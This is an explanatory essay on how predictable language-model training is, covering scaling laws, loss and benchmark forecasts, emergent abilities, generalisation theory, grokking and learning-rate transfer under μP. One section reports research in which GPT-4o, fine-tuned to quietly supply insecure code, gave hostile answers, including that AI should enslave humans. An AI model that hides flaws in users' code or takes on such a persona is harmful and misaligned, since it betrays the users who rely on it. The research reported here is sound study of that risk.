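When a team repeats a language model's pre-training, the loss comes out almost the same each time. If the team trains models of several sizes and plots their losses, the trend is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. A formula fitted to such a trend, relating a model's loss to its size, data or computing power, is called a scaling law. The regularity of these trends is the strongest evidence against the view that machine learning is a black art. A scaling law can predict the loss even though nobody knows why the trend holds, just as Newton's law of gravity predicted how objects move without explaining what causes gravity.

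### The curve and its floor

A language model's loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The unit is the nat. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 10 per cent gives 2.30. The model's overall loss is the average over a large amount of text.

The simplest scaling law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

L is the final training loss and C is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the run is, because nobody could always guess the next word of a text. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size and α sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

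Each time compute grows by the same factor, the reducible loss shrinks by the same fraction. Suppose it falls from 1.00 to 0.63 when compute rises a hundredfold. Then 100^(−α) = 0.63, which makes α about 0.10. After another hundredfold increase, the reducible loss should be 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40. Progress on this curve is predictable, but halving the reducible loss takes about a thousand times the compute.

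The floor E is easy to overlook, since two runs cannot reveal it. Suppose E is 1.50, so that the first two runs have losses of 2.50 and 2.13. A team that assumes there is no floor can fit both runs perfectly and still go badly wrong later:

| Compute, compared with the first run | True loss | Forecast without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 10,000 | 1.90 | 1.81 |
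| 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.66 | 1.32 |

The last forecast is below 1.50, the lowest loss any model can reach. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports the same error with Pythia, a public family of language models. A formula without E, fitted to the five smallest models, gave a loss 0.50 nats too low for the model with 12 billion weights. Adding E cut the average error on the larger models from about 22 per cent to 6 per cent for one version of the training data and 10 per cent for another.

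### GPT-4 and after

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a run that large was too expensive to tune by trial and error, so the company developed training methods that behaved predictably at every size. It trained smaller models in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted their losses with a curve that levels off at a minimum value. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using its early results, the company used the curve to forecast the final loss on company code that was not in the training data. The actual loss was very close to the forecast.

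OpenAI was forecasting how a familiar method would perform at a larger size, which is easier than judging which of two new research ideas will win. The result is still impressive over such a range. But OpenAI published a graph without giving a number for the error, and it kept the amount of compute secret. It also might not have published a failed forecast.

OpenAI also tried to forecast a practical skill: how often GPT-4 would solve the programming problems in HumanEval, which are marked by running the model's code. It based the forecasts on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered the forecasts before GPT-4's training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

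OpenAI also mentions a task on which a trend reversed. In Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse, but GPT-4 did far better than any of them. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse.

Outsiders can check more recent forecasts in greater detail. The Marin Community, an open research group, trained a set of language models called Delphi with one recipe at many sizes. Its description of one of these models, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, reports a forecast that the group registered in advance. The largest model, with 25 billion weights, used about 300 times as much compute as the runs used to make the forecast, and its loss came within 0.2 per cent of the prediction.

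A forecast's error can look misleadingly small as a percentage of the total loss, because the total changes so little. In the example above, a 1 per cent error at a loss of 1.90 equals the improvement from about 60 per cent more compute. A 0.2 per cent error corresponds to only about 10 per cent more compute, so a forecast as close as Delphi's would be precise enough for planning.

Companies now use scaling laws to choose designs as well as to forecast the final run. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a "scaling ladder", a series of models of increasing size that the company trains again for each proposed change. It measures the result as an efficiency gain, which is the compute the old design would need to match the new one, divided by the compute the new one used. Suppose the old design reaches a loss of 2.13 and the new one reaches 2.10 with the same compute. To match the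 new design, the old one would have to cut its reducible loss from 0.63 to 0.60. That would take (0.63 ÷ 0.60)^10 times the compute, so the efficiency gain is about 1.6.

Microsoft AI makes this comparison at several sizes because the benefits of a new design or dataset often shrink as compute grows. It also measures efficiency in more than one way. One rejected design was nearly as efficient as the existing one when measured by arithmetic operations (an efficiency gain of 0.94) but clearly worse when measured by training time (0.73).

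Forecasting the whole training run can also expose faults early. Bergsma (2026), in *Scaling with Collapse*, reports that under efficient training settings the loss curves of models of different sizes have the same shape once rescaled, and that a departure from that shape is an early sign of trouble. This check might have helped the SmolLM3 team, whose faulty run had a healthy-looking loss curve.

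### Different curves through the same points

Even when a forecast succeeds, the small runs may also have fitted other forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual law, which has separate terms for the number of weights and the amount of data, to four published sets of runs. They then searched for other curves that fitted the same runs at least as well as the one produced by the standard procedure, and extended all of them to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

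These factors correspond to much smaller errors in loss. With an α of 0.10, fourteen times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 23 per cent. But a company deciding how many processors to buy needs to know the compute, where the difference is very large. Part of that difference came from software that had stopped before reaching the best fit. In an artificial example, however, Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that two curves could differ 75-fold even when both were within 1 per cent of the best possible fit.

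Delphi was one of the four sets, so the same runs that produced an excellent forecast could also have produced poor ones. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods for predicting the losses of Delphi's seven largest runs. The usual law, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, missed by 0.149 nats on average, compared with 0.018 for the Delphi team's own forecast. In the earlier example, an error of 0.149 nats at the larger sizes corresponds to a hundredfold difference in compute. The best method in *Meta Models* reduced the average error to 0.009 nats but missed the largest run by 0.032.

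Choosing a forecasting method therefore takes judgement, much as choosing hyperparameters does. A team has some reason to trust a method that has already given it several good forecasts. If it is fitting its first curve, it should work out how far the predictions of other plausible curves diverge before paying to train the large model.

### When every step has to be right

A team that forecasts loss accurately may still not know how well the model will do useful work, which is what the team most wants to know. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports on models with about a billion weights, trained with different learning rates and batch sizes. Every final loss was within 1 per cent of the lowest, but the settings that gave the lowest loss did not give the best benchmark score.

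A score can also jump while the underlying skill improves smoothly. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the answer counts only if all of them are right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model solves the problem with probability p^20:

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 14 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
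| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

A model that gets 70 per cent of steps right will probably score zero on a test of 100 problems that each require many correct steps in a row. Its builders may conclude that it lacks the ability altogether, and then be surprised when a larger model solves a third of the problems.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, you can't predict an emergent ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, when their scores rose sharply. Wei and colleagues suggested that further scaling might bring more new abilities.

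In their 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic answers with some correct digits, the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a near miss.

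The table of 20 steps shows how their explanation works and why it doesn't fully solve the forecasting problem. Someone who needs a working program gets no benefit from one with 18 correct steps out of 20, so for that person the jump is real. A team could forecast the accuracy per step and raise it to the 20th power, but that would magnify small errors. If the team forecast 0.95 and the true figure was 0.97, it would expect the model to solve 36 per cent of the problems, but the model would solve 54 per cent.

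Later work supports Schaeffer's group on many of the jumps, but the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that some persist under smoother scoring. In some experiments, models that differ only in their random seeds fall into two clusters, one with the ability and one without, even though the average over many seeds can rise gradually with size. Near the size at which the ability appears, a team might be able to forecast what share of training runs will produce it, but not whether its own run will.

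*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a different kind of counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A network with too few layers fails under any scoring method. So real thresholds exist, but one artificial task doesn't show that the famous jumps on benchmarks have the same cause. A threshold also need not be mysterious, since someone who understands the task can work out how many layers it requires.

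### How often benchmark forecasts hold

The dispute over jumps concerns more than a few exceptions, because many benchmarks don't follow a simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined an earlier project's results on 46 tasks to test whether downstream performance (how well a model does on actual tasks) followed a simple function of the model's loss. It did so for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or showed no trend.

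They also found that small decisions could reverse a conclusion. In one case, they compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. Models trained on RedPajama seemed to do better for a given loss when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but with the same models and test scores, those trained on C4 seemed to do better when loss was measured on computer code.

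Some of the irregular results may be due more to the experiments than to the tasks. The models in the earlier project had at most 6.9 billion weights, and some tasks may have been too hard for any of them. Lourie and colleagues found that a yes-or-no reading test showed no trend in another project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A multiple-choice test of common sense gave a clean curve in one project and an irregular one in the other, which used fewer answer choices. The 39 per cent figure therefore describes one set of tasks and models, and a team shouldn't treat it as the chance that its own forecast will work. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites other work in which accuracy often followed a simple curve under controlled conditions.

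One response is to let a program find the shape of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve. Because the network needs some of the model's earlier scores, it is more useful for deciding whether to continue a training run than whether to start one. It also replaces a formula anyone can inspect with another network whose predictions are hard to explain.

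van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way round the problem of small models that score zero. They made the benchmark easier by giving the models part of the solution, and increased the help in small steps. In one version, the model saw the beginning of a worked solution. In another, it saw the whole solution with some of the words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that solved almost nothing alone.

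They then fitted one formula to both compute and help. Its central part is an S-shaped function of

β₁ × C + β₂ × H + β₃,

where C is now the logarithm of compute, H is the amount of help, and the three β's are numbers fitted to the data. Because C and H enter as a sum, help can stand in for compute. Suppose β₁ is 2 for each tenfold increase in compute and β₂ is 8 for a complete solution. Then three-quarters of a solution adds 6, exactly as much as a thousandfold increase in compute. By testing a small model with that much help, the team learns roughly how a model with a thousand times the compute will do with none.

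The method worked well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast the largest Delphi model's score from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. In this test, the help came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the choice of each word. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9 per cent, while a standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they tested, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

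The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the main results leave out cases in which every model already scored above zero, which would have given the standard curve more usable data. The large models also already existed, so these were tests on held-back results rather than forecasts. The average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with only the original run at most sizes, but 3.3 when the researchers averaged over extra random seeds. Hinting also requires worked solutions, which are hard to obtain for problems that only the best models can solve.

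### Insecure code and unrelated questions

All these methods forecast a score that somebody has already decided to measure. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues reported a change in behaviour that no existing curve covered. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

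They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because the researchers could not have picked those questions for their striking answers.

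*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code was just as flawed in those examples, so the flaws alone cannot explain the effect. The model had apparently learned something from examples of the assistant harming users who had not asked for insecure code.

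Before publication, Betley's group showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. Asking beforehand was a good precaution, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have expected it. But Betley's group didn't ask for probabilities, so the survey can't show how likely the researchers would have thought the real results were.

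Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), found a pattern of activity inside the model that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made bad answers more common, and weakening it made them rarer. Their explanation is that the model had already learned something like a malicious character from its training text, and the insecure code made that character more prominent. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that the fine-tuning eroded the model's earlier safety training. The two explanations may be compatible, since safety training could be what normally suppresses such a character. But the evidence does not fit the idea that any further training causes this erosion, because secure code did not have the same effect as insecure code.

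Other experiments suggest that model size was not the main obstacle to predicting this effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models with as few as half a billion weights on bad medical advice and other data. A cheap experiment could have revealed it years earlier if anyone had thought to ask a model trained on bad code about ruling the world. Researchers can now expect similar effects from other narrow training on harmful answers, but they have no formula for how often a given model will misbehave.

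### Range and price

The best forecasts reach a long way beyond the small runs, but they cover few quantities:

| Quantity | Compute, compared with the largest small run | Result | Made in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code | at least 10,000 times | Close, but no figure published | Yes |
| GPT-4's success on HumanEval, without the 15 hardest problems | at least 1,000 times | Close for most groups of problems | Yes |
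| Loss of the largest Delphi model | about 300 times | Within 0.2% | Yes |
| That model's score on GSM8K, using hints | 1,000 times | Within 3 points | No |
| Hostile answers after training on insecure code | No curve existed | Highly surprising to researchers | No |

Each small run takes little computation, but a forecast requires many of them. Delphi's 81 smaller runs used at most 3 × 10^20 operations each, and the largest model used 10^23. If all 81 had used the maximum, their total would have been 24 per cent of the largest model's. The true share is lower because many were much smaller.

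A team can also find a scaling law using much smaller models if it tunes them well enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. The curves were accurate near the data but unreliable much further out, mainly because small models give a poor estimate of the floor E. This made it hard to decide between two transformer designs that differ in where they rescale the numbers passing between layers. The older design would eventually overtake the one now in general use if each had its own floor, but not if they shared one. The researchers preferred the current design because it did better at the sizes they had tested and was easier to tune.

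Tuning mattered more than any other part of the method. With 4 configurations at each size, the researchers saw no law, and with 16 they could not fit one reliably. With 64 they could see a curve, but they needed 256 to make it accurate. Small models need this much search because good configurations are rarer for them. Among models with 4 million weights, 7.9 per cent of random configurations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries would find a good configuration 28 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 73 per cent for the larger.

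The search takes little compute compared with training a large model, because compute grows with the square of model size when the data grows in proportion. According to Lourie and colleagues, one run with a billion weights uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million. Trying 256 configurations at each of four sizes, from 4 to 34 million weights, would use about a third of the compute of a single billion-weight run. A team that stops after four tries per size saves most of that compute, but it will see only scattered points and may well conclude that small models are unpredictable.

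## Theories of why training is hard to predict

Developers can use scaling laws to forecast a network's loss, but the laws don't explain why large networks do well on new data. The standard mathematical theory of learning gave good reasons to expect them to do badly. Researchers still disagree about whether a better theory can replace it or whether training is too complicated for anyone to understand fully.

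### What the older theory promised

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the older approach, statistical learning theory. It compares a model's error on its training examples with its error on new examples from the same source, and calls the difference the generalisation gap. A team can measure the training error directly, so if it knows the gap is small, it knows roughly how the model will do in use.

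The theory limits the gap by asking how many different models training could have produced. In the simplest version, training picks one of N possible models using m examples. With 95 per cent probability, the gap for every one of those models is then at most

√(ln(40N) ÷ (2m)).

The limit grows with the number of models, N, because having more models makes it more likely that one will fit the examples by luck. It shrinks as the number of examples, m, grows because a model is less likely to fit many examples by luck.

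The formula gives no useful guarantee for a modern network. For a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, and 50,000 training pictures, it limits the gap to at most 1,900 percentage points, but an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points from the same pictures, the network could have only 11 weights. Theorists have subtler measures of a network's flexibility than a count of possible models, but Sterkenburg and colleagues report that the resulting guarantees are also uninformative for modern networks.

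In practice, the theory meant keeping models simple, or at least giving up some fit to the training data for simplicity. A model that is too simple misses real patterns, while one that is too flexible learns chance patterns in its training data. Yet many huge networks fit every training example perfectly and still do well on new ones, though by this reasoning they should do badly.

### Pictures with random labels

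Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how little the older theory could explain about generalization. They trained a network with 1,649,402 weights on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They then gave every training picture a random label, so a frog might be labeled a truck, and trained the same network again without retuning the hyperparameters.

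| Training labels | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The random labels had no relation to the pictures, so the network could fit them only by memorising them. It did so perfectly, and training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. The networks fitted the training set even when the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise. Another network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on more than a million pictures with random labels from a thousand classes.

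The experiment shows that any explanation of the gap must take into account the data, not only the architecture and the training method. The architecture and method were the same in both rows of the table, yet the gap was 14 points in one and 90 in the other. A guarantee based only on those two would have to cover both cases, and so allow for a gap of 90 points.

Regularisation, a family of techniques that discourage memorising, didn't explain the difference either, because the results in the table come from training without it. Adding two common regularisation techniques raised the accuracy on new pictures to 89.05 per cent, a useful gain but only a small part of the network's success.

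### Double descent and grokking

The older theory predicts that as a model grows, its error on new data should first fall and then rise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues tested this by training models of increasing size on the same data. The error did fall and then rise, peaking at about the size where a model was just large enough to fit every training example. In still larger models it fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum, a pattern they called "double descent".

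A small example suggests why extra weights can be harmless. Suppose the delivery firm records each distance twice, from the van's odometer and from a map, and its model has a weight for each reading. The only training record is a 10-minute delivery for which both readings are 2 kilometres. Any two weights that add up to 5 fit this record perfectly, such as 2.5 and 2.5, or 50 for the odometer and −45 for the map. On the next trip, the odometer shows 2.1 kilometres and the map shows 2. The first pair of weights predicts 10.25 minutes and the second predicts 15.

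If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by equal amounts and ends at 2.5 and 2.5, even though nothing in the training objective rules out 50 and −45. Zhang and colleagues point out that in linear models like this one, gradient descent always ends at a solution with small weights. Many theorists now think something similar happens in deep networks, and that training tends to find a simple model among the countless ones that fit the data perfectly.

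Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this explanation relies on the older theory for its authority. A theorem in that theory connected a simple class of models with a small gap, but no theorem connects small weights in a single model with good predictions. In the delivery example, if the odometer shows more than the map distance only when a driver gets lost, an extra 100 metres might really add five minutes, and the weights 50 and −45 would be right. A preference for small weights helps only on problems that happen to suit it, so the theorists still have to explain why it helps with photographs and language, a question much like the one Russell called "anyone's guess".

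Grokking is an unexpected improvement that comes with longer training rather than a larger model. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI described it in small transformers that learned tables of modular arithmetic. In one experiment, a network trained on half the entries in a division table and was tested on the rest. It got the training entries right within about a thousand updates but took nearly a million to do as well on the others.

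Nanda and colleagues later looked inside such a network and found measures of its internal calculation that changed gradually long before the accuracy jumped. Someone tracking those measures would have seen progress that couldn't be seen from the accuracy alone. But these were tiny networks trained on artificial tasks, and the right measures became clear only after somebody had worked out what the network was calculating.

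### The argument that some opacity will remain

Stein and Raidl offer a general reason why such surprises keep happening. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The training of a neural network is a complex dynamical system, meaning roughly one whose many parts affect each other as it changes over time.
2. It is sensitive to how the weights start.
3. Its updates feed back on themselves, because each change to a weight alters the gradients that determine later changes.
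4. It depends on the training data and their order.
5. Each of these properties limits what researchers can understand.
6. Removing the properties would fundamentally change how the networks learn.
7. Some opacity may therefore be irreducible.

Training is a dynamical system, since it has a state (the weights) and a rule for getting from one state to the next. Scientists don't agree on what makes a system "complex", as Stein and Raidl acknowledge, so whether training is complex matters less to the argument than whether it has the three properties.

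To illustrate sensitivity, they imagine a ball on the ridge of a roof. A tiny push decides whether it rolls down the left side or the right. They also give a numerical example from the study of animal populations:

next value = 4 × value × (1 − value).

The tenth value is 0.530 if the starting value is 0.51, and 0.996 if it is 0.52. A biologist who can't measure the starting population to within 0.01 can't predict the tenth generation.

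Networks are less like this than the examples suggest. Stein and Raidl say that the strategy for drawing the starting weights matters more than their exact values. They cite a study in which changing the strategy altered the test error by up to 12 per cent, and another, by Kaiming He and colleagues, in which a network learned with one strategy and failed to learn with another. Although the outcome in the second study was highly sensitive to the choice of strategy, it could be predicted with a page of algebra. Each layer of the network set negative numbers to zero, which on average halved the signal's mean square, so that after 30 layers only about a billionth was left. Doubling the variance of the starting weights made up for the loss, and the network learned.

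When only the random seed changes, average results usually vary little, as Picard's 10,000 runs showed. But small changes can greatly alter the outcome in special cases, such as when the learning rate is near the fractal border or the model is just large enough to acquire a new ability.

The point about feedback is stronger, and it probably helps explain why nobody has a usable formula for the path of the weights in a realistic network. Stein and Raidl conclude that researchers have to rely on experiments and statistics, with all the weaknesses of both. The many improvements to the transformer that failed in other people's code support this conclusion. But feedback doesn't rule out every formula. In Stein and Raidl's example of predators and prey, equations describe how the two populations rise and fall, even though nobody can follow each hunt.

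Every learning system must depend on its data. The worry is that people can't foresee the effects. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in which an invisible change to one training picture reversed a model's answers on 16 of 30 test pictures. That is alarming, but Koh and Liang had calculated the change to have this effect. Someone with the right mathematics could work out in advance what the change was likely to do, even though inspecting the picture would have given no warning.

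The last step of the argument is the weakest. Stein and Raidl are surely right that a network without feedback or any dependence on data would not learn as present networks do, so these properties will remain. But it follows that the opacity will remain too only if the properties always prevent understanding, and He's explanation shows that they don't. In their conclusion, Stein and Raidl say cautiously in one place that some sources of opacity "may be irreducible", but in another they suspect that most attempts to reduce opacity are a "pipe dream". They also recommend looking for a coarser level of description, which is what their most direct opponents are doing.

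### Sensitive details and steady averages

A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, and their individual paths are too sensitive to small disturbances to predict. Yet if you slowly halve the volume at a constant temperature, the pressure doubles. This happens reliably because pressure is an average over so many collisions that the differences between them cancel out.

The population formula has steady averages too. For nearly every starting value, the values average 0.5 in the long run, and a third of them fall below 0.25. We can predict this confidently even if we can't tell whether the tenth value will be 0.530 or 0.996. Whether training is predictable therefore depends on what one wants to predict.

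Simon, Kunin and colleagues build their case on this idea in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They agree with Stein and Raidl that the obstacle is complexity, not lack of access, but they are optimistic because few other sciences have such access to what they study. They propose a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training moves a network's weights, by analogy with the mechanics of moving bodies. It would start from the basic facts of training and predict averages and other summary quantities, such as the loss, its curvature, and statistics of the weights and internal activity, rather than each individual weight.

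They give five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging, and are frank about the gaps:

| Evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cases with exact solutions | Networks without the fixed functions that make them non-linear | A general solution for realistic networks |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Networks with infinitely many neurons per layer | Proof that real networks are close enough to the limit |
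| Simple measured laws | Scaling laws | A way to derive the exponents in advance |
| Theories of hyperparameters | Learning rates that carry over from small to large models | A full explanation of why they carry over so well |
| Similar results from different systems | Image generators with different architectures that turn the same noise into nearly the same picture | Agreement on how to measure similarity inside networks |

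Simple cases can already explain some odd behaviour. One example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, with no other function between them, and has to learn the right product of the weights. While both weights are tiny, the gradient for each is tiny too, because it is proportional to the other weight. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. If a network has to learn three separate products, with targets of 2, 1 and 0.5, and each product starts at 0.001, they reach half their final size after 1.9, 3.5 and 6.2 units of time. A graph of the loss shows long flat stretches between drops. School-level calculus can predict when each drop will happen in this case, though a builder might take it for a mysterious breakthrough.

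Feedback can itself produce a regular pattern in training. The sharpness of the loss is how fast its slope changes in the direction where the loss curves most. In the delivery firm's one-weight example, the slope changes by 8 per unit of weight, so the sharpness is 8. Steps become unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2 ÷ learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.25, that limit is also 8, which is why the weight would jump between 3 and 7 forever.

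Simon and colleagues describe experiments on three architectures in which the sharpness rose during training until it reached about 2 ÷ learning rate, the limit, then hovered there while the loss kept falling. Theorists have since explained that the sharpness hovers because, when the weights start to swing back and forth, the swings push them towards a flatter region, where the swings die down. Here the feedback that Stein and Raidl blame for opacity keeps an important quantity close to a known value. However, the experiments used every training example for each update, and the theory doesn't yet fully cover the smaller batches that most builders use. It also doesn't explain why the sharpness rises.

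Simon and colleagues also respond to the complaint that decades of theory have achieved little. They argue that large, successful networks are recent, that many more people now study them, and that other sciences took decades too. These points make progress plausible but don't show that it will come. Another complaint is that theorists understand only toy models. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one part can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole.

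Other critics say that a model's behaviour is what matters, and that a theory of averages is too fine-grained to capture it. Simon and colleagues largely agree. They compare their programme to physics, and say the field will also need counterparts to biology, to study models' inner mechanisms, and to psychology, to study their behaviour. This is a large concession, because even a perfect theory of loss and sharpness would not have let Betley's group predict that training on insecure code would make a chatbot hostile.

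The paper's title is a forecast by people who work on the theory, and they admit that the theory still plays little part in everyday practice. Its best practical success so far has been with the learning rate, which was Chollet's example of something people tune by "magic spells".

### A learning rate that carries over

Under the usual rules for scaling up a network, the best learning rate changes with the model's size, so a team can't reliably find it on a small model and reuse it on a very large one. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) found that the best learning rate for a simple image network shifted about tenfold as its width, the number of neurons in a layer, grew from 256 to 8,192.

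A learning rate that works for a neuron with few inputs may be too high for one with many. Many of the terms in a neuron's weighted sum cancel at first because the starting weights are random, but each update moves a weight in a direction that depends on the sign of its input, so the updates' effects on the sum add up. Suppose every input has size 1 and Adam moves every weight by 0.001. With 256 inputs, the neuron's sum changes by 0.256. With 8,192, it changes by 8.192, which may be enough to wreck the training. Dividing the learning rate by 32 brings the change back to 0.256.

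Lowering the learning rate everywhere would make a language model's embedding layer learn 32 times too slowly. This first layer is a table that gives each token its own list of numbers. The model looks up a row of the table without adding across the width, so the layer doesn't need a smaller step. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is a set of rules for how the starting weights and learning rate of each kind of layer should change with width. The rules are meant to let every layer learn as fast as it can without the changes growing out of control. The best overall learning rate then stays nearly the same as the model grows.

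Yang and colleagues tested this on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights. They tried 256 configurations on a model with 13 million weights and copied the best one to BERT-large. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once, rather than 256 times. The copied settings gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

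Yang and colleagues also tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights by searching on a model with 40 million, which took 7 per cent as much compute as the full training run. The result was about as good as the original GPT-3 model of twice the size. However, they disclose that the model they retrained for comparison mistakenly used a different form of attention, the component that relates tokens to each other. They had also trained their own model with more precise arithmetic after it kept diverging. Some of the improvement may come from these differences.

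They reported limits to the method from the start. It doesn't carry over settings meant to prevent memorising, because those also depend on the amount of data. The best spread of starting weights didn't carry over well to models with more layers. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that people still disagree about depth. It also found that the learning rate didn't carry over in one newer kind of transformer until the researchers changed its scaling rules.

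Copying settings from a small model to a large one worked, but the reason was unclear. The method is useful only if the small model has nearly the same best learning rate as the large one while still making much worse predictions. Yang and colleagues call the best learning rate a "macroscopic" quantity, like the pressure of a gas, and the network's exact behaviour a "microscopic" one. They could not explain why the best learning rate stabilises at a much smaller model size than the exact behaviour does. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) addresses this question for plain gradient descent, but most builders of language models use versions of Adam.

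### Right recipe, wrong reason?

Many developers adopted μP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists several open language models that used variants of μP, and notes signs of similar methods in Llama 4 and Grok-2. Its measurements show that μP's assumptions hold only briefly during real training.

The calculation above assumes that updates line up with the inputs far better than the existing weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. In Kosson and colleagues' runs, the advantage soon disappeared in both narrow and wide networks. After that, a wide network needed updates of about the same size, relative to its weights, as a narrow one, so the smaller learning rate that μP prescribes for wide networks should have been too small.

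What rescued it was weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the long run, the size of the updates relative to the weights is proportional to

√(learning rate × weight decay).

Suppose a team makes its model 16 times as wide, so μP divides the learning rate by 16. The relative updates shrink to a quarter of their former size unless the team also multiplies the weight decay by 16, which keeps them the same. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates carried over well only when weight decay was increased in this way, which eventually cancels the correction that μP makes. In their view, μP mainly keeps updates small early in training. They could largely replace it with a longer or stronger warm-up, a common practice in which the learning rate starts low and rises.

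Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, used a different method to find which parts of μP matter. For transformers trained with a version of Adam, μP differs from the usual rules in four ways, so they tested all 16 combinations. Nearly all the benefit came from the higher learning rate in the embedding layer. Adding that one change to the usual rules made them about as good as μP, and removing it from μP brought back the instability.

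The two results are compatible, though they may seem to credit different causes. Kalra and Barkeshli kept the product of learning rate and weight decay constant at every width, which is the condition that Kosson and colleagues found necessary. With that in place, the embedding layer was the main remaining difference. The theory was still useful to builders because it gave them a rule that saved a great deal of computing. Unlike a learning rate chosen out of habit, it also included claims definite enough for other people to measure and correct. But for several years, builders' explanation of why the rule worked was partly wrong.

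### Three kinds of "we don't know"

When practitioners say that nobody can predict training, they may mean that no theory exists yet, that none is possible, or that using one would take too many resources. The evidence for these claims is very different.

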